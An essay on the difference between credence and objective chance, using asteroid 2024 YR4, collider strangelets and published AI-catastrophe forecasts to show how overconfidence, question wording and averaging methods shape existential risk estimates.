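# Does Being Wrong About a Probability Change the Probability of the Event? Overconfidence and Estimates of Existential Risk

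## What an error about a risk can and cannot change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers, physicists and forecasters have estimated the probability of many such risks, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, accidents in particle colliders, and the failure or misuse of artificial intelligence. These estimates often rest on thin evidence, and most can't be checked against an outcome. Critics say the estimators are overconfident, and some readers take this criticism as evidence about the danger itself. To judge whether it is, we need to distinguish how confident a person is that something will happen from how likely it is to happen whatever anyone thinks. The word "probability" tends to hide this distinction because it is used for both.

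The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a clear example. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, on an orbit that would bring it close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the agency's estimate of the probability of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next night's data lowered the estimate to 1.5%, and another night's data lowered it to 0.28%. By 24 February, the date of the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) to the United Nations, it was 0.004%. The asteroid was never a threat to human survival. NASA now estimates that it is 53 to 67 metres across, enough to cause localized damage, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in *Existential Risks* (2002) that an asteroid would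 probably need to be more than one kilometre across, and more likely three to ten, to end human life.

The probability rose and fell because of how astronomers compute it. They take all the orbits that fit the observations so far and calculate what share of them would hit the Earth. Each new observation rules out some orbits, which shrinks the region where the asteroid could pass. As long as the Earth is inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, and the probability rises. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops sharply. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this as a well understood pattern; ESA's own figure peaked at 2.8%. The probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose from 0.8% in mid-February 2025 to 1.7% a few days later and eventually to 4.3%, until observations with the James Webb Space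 Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too. NASA (2026) put this last change down to improved precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path". The asteroid's path had not shifted when the Earth figure rose in January 2025 or fell in late February either.

### Credence, chance and calibration

A person's credence in an event is how confident they are that it will happen, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The chance of the event is the probability it has because of how the world is, whatever anyone believes. NASA's 3.1% was the credence that its data and its model of the orbit supported on one day in February. Most published estimates of existential risk are also credences, although they are not always labeled that way.

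Bostrom's 2002 definition of "existential risk" covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovered would therefore count, even if some people survived. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, however, that humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

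A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as the probabilities she states. For example, it should rain on about one in six of the days for which she announced a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which she claims more knowledge than she has, and it takes two forms. She may state probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so that only 85 in 100 of the events she calls 99% certain occur. Or she may state ranges that are too narrow, so that ranges she is 90% sure contain the true figure miss it half the time. Either form can lead her to overestimate or underestimate a given danger. Somebody may be overconfident in putting the probability of extinction this century at one in a billion or at 99%.

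### Three ways of being wrong

People who call a risk estimate "wrong" may mean that it is far from the event's actual chance, that the evidence does not support it, or that the forecaster's probabilities do not match how often the predicted events happen over many cases. Any of these can be true without the others.

If gravity had already determined by February 2025 that the asteroid would miss, then the chance of impact was 0 and NASA's estimate of 3.1% was 3.1 percentage points too high. Yet the evidence available on 18 February supported that estimate, and a second agency working on the same problem estimated 2.8%. Someone who announced that day that the asteroid would certainly miss, because of a dream, would have been closer to the true chance than either agency but would have had no evidence for the claim.

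Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than of any single one. To test NASA's 3%, one would collect many asteroids to which the agency had at some point given a probability of about 3% and count the impacts. One would have to choose them by that number alone. Asteroids whose probability peaked at 3% and then fell to zero all missed, so a sample of only those would make any agency seem to overestimate the risk. A forecaster can pass this test while being wrong about the chance every time. If one of a hundred asteroids is on a collision course, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart gives each a 1% probability of impact, she is perfectly calibrated, even though the chance for each asteroid was either 0 or 1.

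This test is not available for human extinction. Rain forecasts can be checked every day, but extinction could happen only once. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Steven Stern (2023) applies this point to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 probability of existential catastrophe over the next century. Stern seems right to conclude that there is no basis for thinking Ord's values are properly calibrated. But someone deciding how much to spend on a danger needs to know whether its probability is nearer to 10% or to 0.01%, so Stern gives up too much when he suggests that such numbers are best read as a ranking, in which only the order of the risks matters. Even without a calibration record, we can ask how well the evidence supports the number.

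A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. Suppose that one agency had stuck to 3.1% and another to 0.004%, and that the asteroid misses in 2032. The first agency gave a miss a probability of 96.9% and the second 99.996%, so the miss favours the second forecast only slightly, by a factor of 1.03. It would take about 95 misses by independent asteroids, each with the same pair of forecasts, to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single impact would favour the higher forecast by a factor of about 775. Better measurements of the asteroid's position discredited the 3.1% forecast within a few days, before there was any outcome to observe. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1.

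The fact that a catastrophe has not happened is weak evidence against a modest estimate of its probability, and would be strong evidence only against an estimate that it was nearly certain.

### How a chance should guide a credence

If credence and chance are different things, some rule should connect them, since the point of finding out a chance is to know what to expect. The standard rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis, Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, who in 1980 called it the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture all we know about chance. Let A be an event, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at some time is x, and let E be further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then

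C(A | X and E) = x,

where C is any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the degrees of belief that a reasonable person might start out with before any evidence comes in. In words: on the supposition that the chance is x, be confident to degree x.

Lewis's example of a coin toss at noon shows why the proviso about admissible evidence matters. Someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 50% should believe in heads to degree 50%, even after hearing that the same coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, because that record bears on the next toss only through the chance, which she is already certain about. In the afternoon a reliable witness reports that the coin fell heads. Her credence should now be close to 100%, although the chance before the toss was still 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, calls evidence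 admissible if any effect it should have on a person's credence in the outcome comes entirely through that person's credence about the chance. By this test, nearly everything anyone knows now is admissible evidence about a future catastrophe.

A small mistake in stating the rule leads to contradiction. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows that C has to be the initial credence function and that several philosophers, including Lewis in a later paper, used the person's current credences instead. Someone who has watched the coin land heads is certain of heads. If we use her current credences in the formula without counting what she saw as part of the evidence, it implies that she is both certain of heads and 50% confident of it.

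The principle also supports reasoning only from a supposition about the chance to a credence, not from a credence to a chance. It does not even guarantee that a reasonable person's credence matches the true chance. Lewis considers that stronger claim and calls it absurd, since it would mean that if a coin is in fact fair, a person must be 50% confident of heads whether or not she thinks it fair. He writes that a coin has its chance of falling heads "quite regardless of what anyone may believe about it".

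Usually nobody is certain of the chance, and then the principle yields an average. By the ordinary rules of probability, a person's credence in A is the sum, over every value the chance might have, of her credence in A given that value times her credence in the value. The Principal Principle replaces the first factor by the value itself:

C(A | E) = sum over all x of [ x × C(the chance of A is x | E) ].

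A person's credence in an event should equal its expected chance, which is the average of its possible chances weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's illustration, a person has 27% credence that a coin's chance of landing heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 13.5% + 7.7% + 40.8% = 62%.

Now take a catastrophe, and a reader who is torn evenly between two accounts of it. On one account the chance this century is 10%, on the other 0.1%. The expected chance is

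0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%.

The chance is not 5.05% on either account, so the reader can be sure that this number does not equal the chance, yet it is the right credence for her to have. The pessimistic account contributes 5 of the 5.05 percentage points. If the optimists revised their figure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only to 5.005%. If the reader instead lowered her credence in the pessimistic account from 50% to 20%, the total would fall to 2.08%. For someone in her position, refining the 0.1% is therefore mostly wasted effort, and it is more useful to ask how seriously to take the 10%.

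A credence of 5.05% that comes from averaging responds to evidence differently from certainty that the chance is 5.05%. Lewis, borrowing a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls uncertainty that rests on a known chance resilient, because further admissible evidence does not shift it. The torn reader's credence is not resilient. If the century passes without catastrophe, her credence in the pessimistic account should fall from 50% to about 47%, and her expected chance for the next century, if conditions stay the same, to about 4.8%. Two people who agree on 5.05% for this century can also disagree about longer periods. Over ten such centuries, a known chance of 5.05% in each gives about a 60% probability of avoiding catastrophe, while the even split between 10% and 0.1% gives about 67%.

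### Hazards that depend on a fixed fact

Some of the most discussed existential risks don't have an intermediate chance for a forecaster to estimate, as coin tosses and weather do. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, "up" and "down", and physicists have speculated about strange matter, which would also contain a third. As *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts, some hypothesized that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter and able to convert atomic nuclei into more strange matter, and that a particle collider might produce small, negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets. If both hypotheses were true, and a strangelet interacted readily enough with normal matter, it could grow inside the Earth until it had consumed the planet.

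*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) breaks the strangelet scenario into five conditions: stable strange matter must exist, negatively charged strangelets must be able to hold together, the collisions must be able to make them, a strangelet must survive being slowed down in the surrounding matter, and it must then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Kent says most physicists find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* compares strangelets forming in a hot collision to ice forming in hot water.

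The first two conditions concern the nature of matter, so each holds either always or never. If stable strange matter does not exist, the chance of this disaster is 0 in every collision in every collider. If all five conditions hold, the outcome of any single collision may still depend on luck, but a collider produces so many collisions that the chance of disaster over its working life could be close to 1. Someone who says "one in a million" is dividing her credence between a world where the chance is 0 and a world where it is near 1, and giving the second a millionth of it. The chance is not one in a million in either world. Her number measures her uncertainty about strange matter, so it would be a mistake to picture the collider as a lottery with a million tickets.

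Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Kent relates that the writer Pearl Buck later quoted the physicist Arthur Compton as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. No such calculation seems to have existed. The technical analysis gave reasons not to expect a runaway reaction but contained nothing resembling a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested in 2000 that Compton had made the figure up. Bostrom writes that physicists now know the outcome was impossible. Compton's number was therefore too high, and the analysis he appealed to didn't support it, but neither error affected whether the atmosphere could ignite.

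Bostrom nevertheless counts the test as an existential risk of its time, because people had to use the knowledge they had to decide whether to go ahead. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the similar example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. The traveller outside needs a credence even though the lion is either there or not. Bostrom uses probability here in an epistemic sense, meaning roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. An estimate can be right in that sense even when the chance turns out to have been 0.

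Other hazards are less settled in advance. Whether a nuclear war breaks out depends on decisions that nobody has yet made and accidents that have not yet happened, so the chance itself may change. Lewis illustrates this with a walker in a labyrinth who tosses a coin at each fork. At 11:00 she has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed into a bad region and the chance is 26%, but at 11:45 she is close to the centre and it is 78%. Her chances changed because she moved, whereas NASA's numbers changed because astronomers learned something. When a published risk estimate rises or falls, headlines seldom make clear which kind of change occurred.

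### Does the answer depend on what chance is?

Philosophers disagree about what a chance is, and some deny that there are any. The disagreement matters less here than one might fear.

On the propensity view, a chance is a physical tendency of a set-up, such as the tendency of a tritium atom to decay within the year. A mistaken belief about the atom isn't part of the set-up, so it doesn't change the tendency. On Humean views, chances are facts about the overall pattern of events in the world. In Lewis's later version, they are whatever the simplest and most informative summary of that pattern implies. Beliefs are part of the pattern too, but one forecaster's error about asteroids doesn't change the best summary of how asteroids move. Humean views do have a technical difficulty with the Principal Principle. If the pattern of events fixes the chances, then some possible futures, such as a million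 heads in a row, have a small chance of happening but would make the present chances different if they happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* describes the amended principle that several philosophers have adopted in response, and reports wide agreement that the original remains an extremely good approximation.

The views differ more clearly over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Lewis thought that a deterministic world would have no chances strictly between 0 and 1. If he was right and our world is deterministic, every existential risk is like the strangelet in having a chance of either 0 or 1, and any number in between expresses ignorance. Hoefer thinks this cannot be right, because lotteries and card games plainly have objective probabilities whatever physicists discover about the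 fundamental laws. On his account, a coin toss keeps its chance of one half even after the coin has landed. But his examples are processes that people repeat often, and it is harder to say what pattern of events would fix an intermediate chance for something that can happen only once.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that there are no objective probabilities, only people's degrees of belief. On his view, "the probability of the event" refers to nothing beyond people's opinions, so the first way of being wrong, distance from the chance, no longer applies. The other two still do, because a forecaster can ignore her evidence, and events she gives a 90% probability can happen only 60% of the time. There is also still a fact about whether the catastrophe happens, and her miscalibration doesn't affect it. Lewis, who counted himself a subjectivist, answered that there was no need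 to choose between credence and chance, because scientific practice requires both. The practical conclusion for a reader using a risk estimate is much the same on all these views.

### What follows when a forecaster turns out to be wrong

Being wrong about a probability does not change the probability of the event. The error is a fact about the person who made the estimate and has no effect on the asteroid, the air over the test site or the strange quarks.

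Learning of the error, however, can change what one ought to believe. Suppose a reader adopts an expert's estimate of 0.1% for some catastrophe, then discovers that the expert's safety argument left out a mechanism that, if real, would make the chance 10%. If she cannot tell whether the mechanism is real and gives the two possibilities equal weight, her estimate rises from 0.1% to 5.05%, about fifty times higher, although the hazard has not changed. If somebody then acts on the new estimate, for example by closing a laboratory or relaxing a rule, the chance itself may change.

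How a discovered error should change a credence depends on the kind of error. Overconfidence means stating probabilities too near 0 or 1, or ranges that are too narrow, so learning that experts are overconfident does not by itself show that a risk is small. An extreme probability should be moved away from whichever end it is near. If events that an expert calls 1% likely happen 4 times in 100, then her 1% for a catastrophe should, other things equal, become something like 4%. If another expert's 95% events happen only 70 times in 100, his 95% for human extinction should fall to about 70%, which is still a large risk. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument likewise raise a very low estimate and lower a very high one. Correcting a range that is too narrow can also increase the estimated risk. An expert who says "between 1% and 2%" has left one percentage point below the range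 and 98 above it, so widening the range can easily raise the expected chance.

To conclude that the risk is small, we would need another premise, that these experts exaggerate this kind of danger. Some of them may, perhaps because they earn their living working on it or talk only to people who already share their fears. But a record of general overconfidence does not show a bias in one direction, so this premise needs separate evidence.

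The second short cut is to assume that the probability is 50% because nobody knows it. This confuses not knowing a chance with having an even credence in the event. The reader who was torn between 10% and 0.1% did not know the chance either, but her credence was 5.05%. The rule also gives different answers for the same ignorance, depending on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is extinction this century and survival, and each gets equal probability, extinction gets 50%. If the list is extinction chiefly through disease, extinction chiefly through war, extinction from any other cause, and survival, extinction gets 75%. The rule also gives 50% for both the coming decade and the whole century, which can both be right only if there is no risk of extinction in the rest of the century.

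Complete ignorance is rare. Stern cites a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the odds of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Even if his estimate is off by a large factor, the true probability would still be far below one half. New technologies have no comparable record, and Bostrom rightly warns against treating their risks as negligible just because they are hard to quantify. But the lack of a record is no reason to put the risk at 50% either, since 50% is as definite a number as 1 in 300 million and needs justification just as much.

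## Comparing and combining published estimates

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. Many people took it for either a blunder or fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of AI going very badly. In the summer of 2026, the median member of a panel of AI experts gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 2%. These estimates were for different events, so we can't conclude from them that Amodei was the most worried and the panel the least. Before comparing or averaging the estimates, a reader needs to know what event each person had in mind, by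 what date, and on what assumptions about precautions, and it also helps to know who made them.

### What has to happen, and by when

Amodei's estimate shows how easily a number can be cited for a different event from the one it described. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. He said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He mentioned neither extinction nor a date. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so it isn't clear how bad an outcome must be to count. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, cited this interview as an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a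 much more specific prediction than Amodei made. The mistake is understandable, since Axios had explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The highest estimate Scribner collects is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

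The effect of the definition is easiest to see when the same people estimate the probability of both a large event and a small one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

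We can compare estimates with different definitions when one event contains the other. If everyone dies, more than 10% of people die, so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than LEAP's catastrophe (leaving aside an extinction that takes much longer than five years). Hubinger's figure therefore implies a probability of more than 10% for LEAP's event by 2036, which is over five times the panel's figure for less than half the time. He and the median expert do disagree, and by more than you would think from comparing their figures directly. We can't make the same inference from Amodei's estimate, because his "really badly" may cover far more than LEAP's catastrophe does.

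The definition of catastrophe also explains most of what looks alarming in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, which asks experts the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% probability of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million people are about 0.012% of humanity, whereas LEAP's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million. The better comparison is with LEAP's smaller event, which shares the $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts give that event a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens by 2050 at all, which works out to an overall probability of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi figures that Scribner charts range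 from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. The match is rough, since the Delphi experts rated each type of risk separately and counted intangible harms, but the two panels seem much closer in outlook than "2%" and "more than 10%" suggest.

Estimates depend as much on the period they cover as on how they define a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The institute also asked both groups about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which included the death of half of humanity combined with a large drop in wellbeing. For this question, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, according to *Ezra Karger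 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director. The broader definition must explain some of this convergence, but Karger thinks the groups disagree mostly about when AI becomes dangerous.

Estimates for different dates can't be put on a common footing by assuming the same risk every year, because forecasts can put more of the risk in later years. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026, shows catastrophe forecasts from four AI models. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, their median forecast was 0.01% for the next twelve months and 6% by 2050. A constant yearly risk of 0.01% would give about 0.24% by 2050, so the 6% forecast is about 25 times as high. The forecasts place most of the risk in later years, from systems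 that do not exist yet. Hubinger's figure is also about future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low".

### On what assumptions, and from whom

An all-things-considered estimate of the chance of a catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Suppose two analysts agree that the chance is 20% if companies neglect a safeguard and 1% if they install it. One is 90% confident that companies will install it, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The other is only 30% confident, so his is 14.3%. They agree about the technology, so debating it would not bring their estimates closer together.

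Some studies therefore state the condition. LEAP asked for forecasts under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The Delphi study's headline figures assume "business as usual", with no new precautions. When its experts assumed cost-effective precautions instead, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

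A survey can produce a very high estimate because of the condition in its question or because of who answers it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Someone could give that answer and still expect governments to step in and prevent the outcome. The attendees had also chosen to come and had just heard the case for worrying. Among those new to the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

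With these differences in view, the figures look like this. Where a row gives several dates, the probabilities follow in the same order.

| Whose estimate | Event | By when | Stated condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None | More than 10% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | No date | None | 25% |
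| Hinton, August 2026 | AI causes human extinction | No date | None | 10–20% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | Unimpeded AI development | 70% (median) |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.3%, 2%, 5% (medians) |
| The same experts | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% (medians) |
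| The same experts | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%, 5%, 10% (medians) |
| AIRO's four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% (medians) |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or grave intangible harm, for each type of AI risk | 2030 | No new precautions | Over 10% for 18 of 24 types (means) |

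LEAP and AIRO are the easiest to compare, because the institute asked people and models nearly the same question. The models' 6% for 2050 is three times the experts' 2%, but the four models' estimates span a fivefold range that includes the experts' figure, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models' medians for 2050 and 2100 are close to what the experts gave for a world of rapid progress. This may be because the models gave rapid progress a higher probability than the experts did, but the published medians aren't enough to tell.

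### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of these estimates come from people who answered once and never had to defend their answers to someone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked more of its 169 participants, who were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The organizers had spent about six months writing definitions, because the existing literature used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction from AI as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

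Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged these into mixed teams for another round of argument and revision. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that participants typically spent dozens of hours each, and treats the results as the best feasible forecasts of such risks.

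It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100, so for distant dates the organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. They also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about how others see the question. But because it rewards agreement with the group, it doesn't penalize mistakes that the whole group shares.

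These were the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
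| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |

(For a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject.)

Experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes, the one row for which a long physical record exists. If experts simply gave higher numbers for every danger, or did not know how to express a small probability, they should have given higher estimates than the superforecasters here too. The groups disagree where there is no such record, and they disagree more about extinction than about the death of a tenth of humanity.

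Four months of argument did little to close the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters. The specialists' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even this shift might be partly due to news about AI during those months, and that persuasion was "largely a wash".

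The later project with 22 people partly tested whether participants had not converged just because they didn't listen to each other, and Karger thinks that explanation failed. Those 22 spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and could state each other's arguments, yet they barely converged. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found could be expected to narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point.

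Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation for the disagreement. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should move towards one another, but people who look for support for what they already think will not, especially when no outcome in their lifetimes will prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one, and overestimated how worried the others were. These findings don't show which side is right about 2100. Accuracy so far doesn't either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that had come due.

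### How the form of the question moves the answer

The institute also asked 912 college graduates the tournament's questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

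People do not learn that much about AI from a fact about lightning, so one explanation is that many respondents meant only "very unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express that on the scale they were given. An estimate of 2% looks tiny on a percentage scale but enormous next to the probabilities for lightning strikes and future presidents. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI before putting the probability of extinction at around 15%.

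The low answers are no more trustworthy than the high ones. When the institute removed the least likely example from the list, several respondents just chose the lowest number that remained. The experiment also changed the examples and the 1-in-X format at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. The format does have some effect of its own, since *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than the equivalent "5%". Someone who wants to convey "hardly any risk" may therefore need a smaller number in one format than in the other.

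Nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters by the 2024 interview. The effect on these groups is probably smaller, because they think about probabilities more often than the public does and many of them had settled views before the tournament. But even a thousandth of the public's shift would be a factor of 600, far more than the factor of 8 between the AI experts and the superforecasters. Until someone runs that test, a survey median of a few percent for an unprecedented event is better evidence that people won't rule the event out than that they would reject an estimate of 0.3%.

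### Combining estimates that still disagree

Suppose three analysts have answered exactly the same question, with the same definition, date and conditions, and still give 12%, 3% and 0.25%. There are several ways to turn these into one number. The arithmetic mean is

(12% + 3% + 0.25%) / 3 = 5.1%.

The median, or middle value, is 3%. The third method is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), which here gives 0.1364, 0.0309 and 0.0025. It then multiplies the three and takes the cube root, which is 0.0219, and turns that back into a probability:

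0.0219 / (1 + 0.0219) = 2.1%.

This is the same as averaging the log-odds, the logarithms of p/(1−p).

The methods differ in how much a very low or very high answer changes the result. If the lowest answer were 0.0025% instead of 0.25%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0% and the median would not change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.1% to about 0.5%. If instead the highest answer were 60%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 21%, but the geometric mean would rise only to 4.7%. If one analyst answers 0, the geometric mean is 0 whatever the other two answer, unless one of them answers 100%, which makes it undefined.

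Which method is right depends on why the numbers differ. If each number is a chance that the event might really have, the arithmetic mean is correct because it gives the expected chance. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin to choose a second coin. If the first lands heads, we toss a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, we toss one that lands heads 1% of the time. Before the first toss, the probability that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is about 10%. It is also about 10% for tails, so the two probabilities do not add up to 100%.

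Using the geometric mean of odds gives the right answer in this example, since the mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, but only because the example is symmetrical. If the second coin instead lands heads either 49% or 1% of the time, with equal probability, it will land heads about 250 times in a thousand rounds of the whole game. The right credence is therefore 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone relying on 9% would turn down a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails, although it earns $5 a round on average. Likewise, for the reader torn evenly between 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds would give about 1% instead of 5.05%.

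The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when the estimates are several people's imperfect readings of the same evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, but one analyst overstates the odds tenfold and another understates them tenfold. They will report about 9.2% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 4.6%, because multiplying the odds by ten moves the probability many more percentage points than dividing them by ten. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 1%. It only works this well if errors in the two directions balance and the analysts are about equally competent.

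The choice of average makes a big difference in the dispute about AI. With equal weight on the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, the arithmetic mean of their estimates (20% and 0.12%) is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Karger found that the groups' disagreement survived long discussion and seemed to come from different expectations about the long run and different views of how fragile the world is. To me, that looks more like two rival accounts of the world than noise around a shared one, which favours the arithmetic mean across the groups, weighted by the reader's trust in each. Within a group, where people share an account and differ over details, the geometric mean of odds is more reasonable.

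The median is useful when some respondents may have answered carelessly or insincerely, or misread the question, because such answers usually have little effect on it. One tournament participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But the median can also hide real disagreement. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 25%, and a reader who sees only the median won't know that nearly half the group put the risk at 50%. LEAP and AIRO publish medians, whereas the Delphi study publishes means, which is another reason to expect higher numbers from it.

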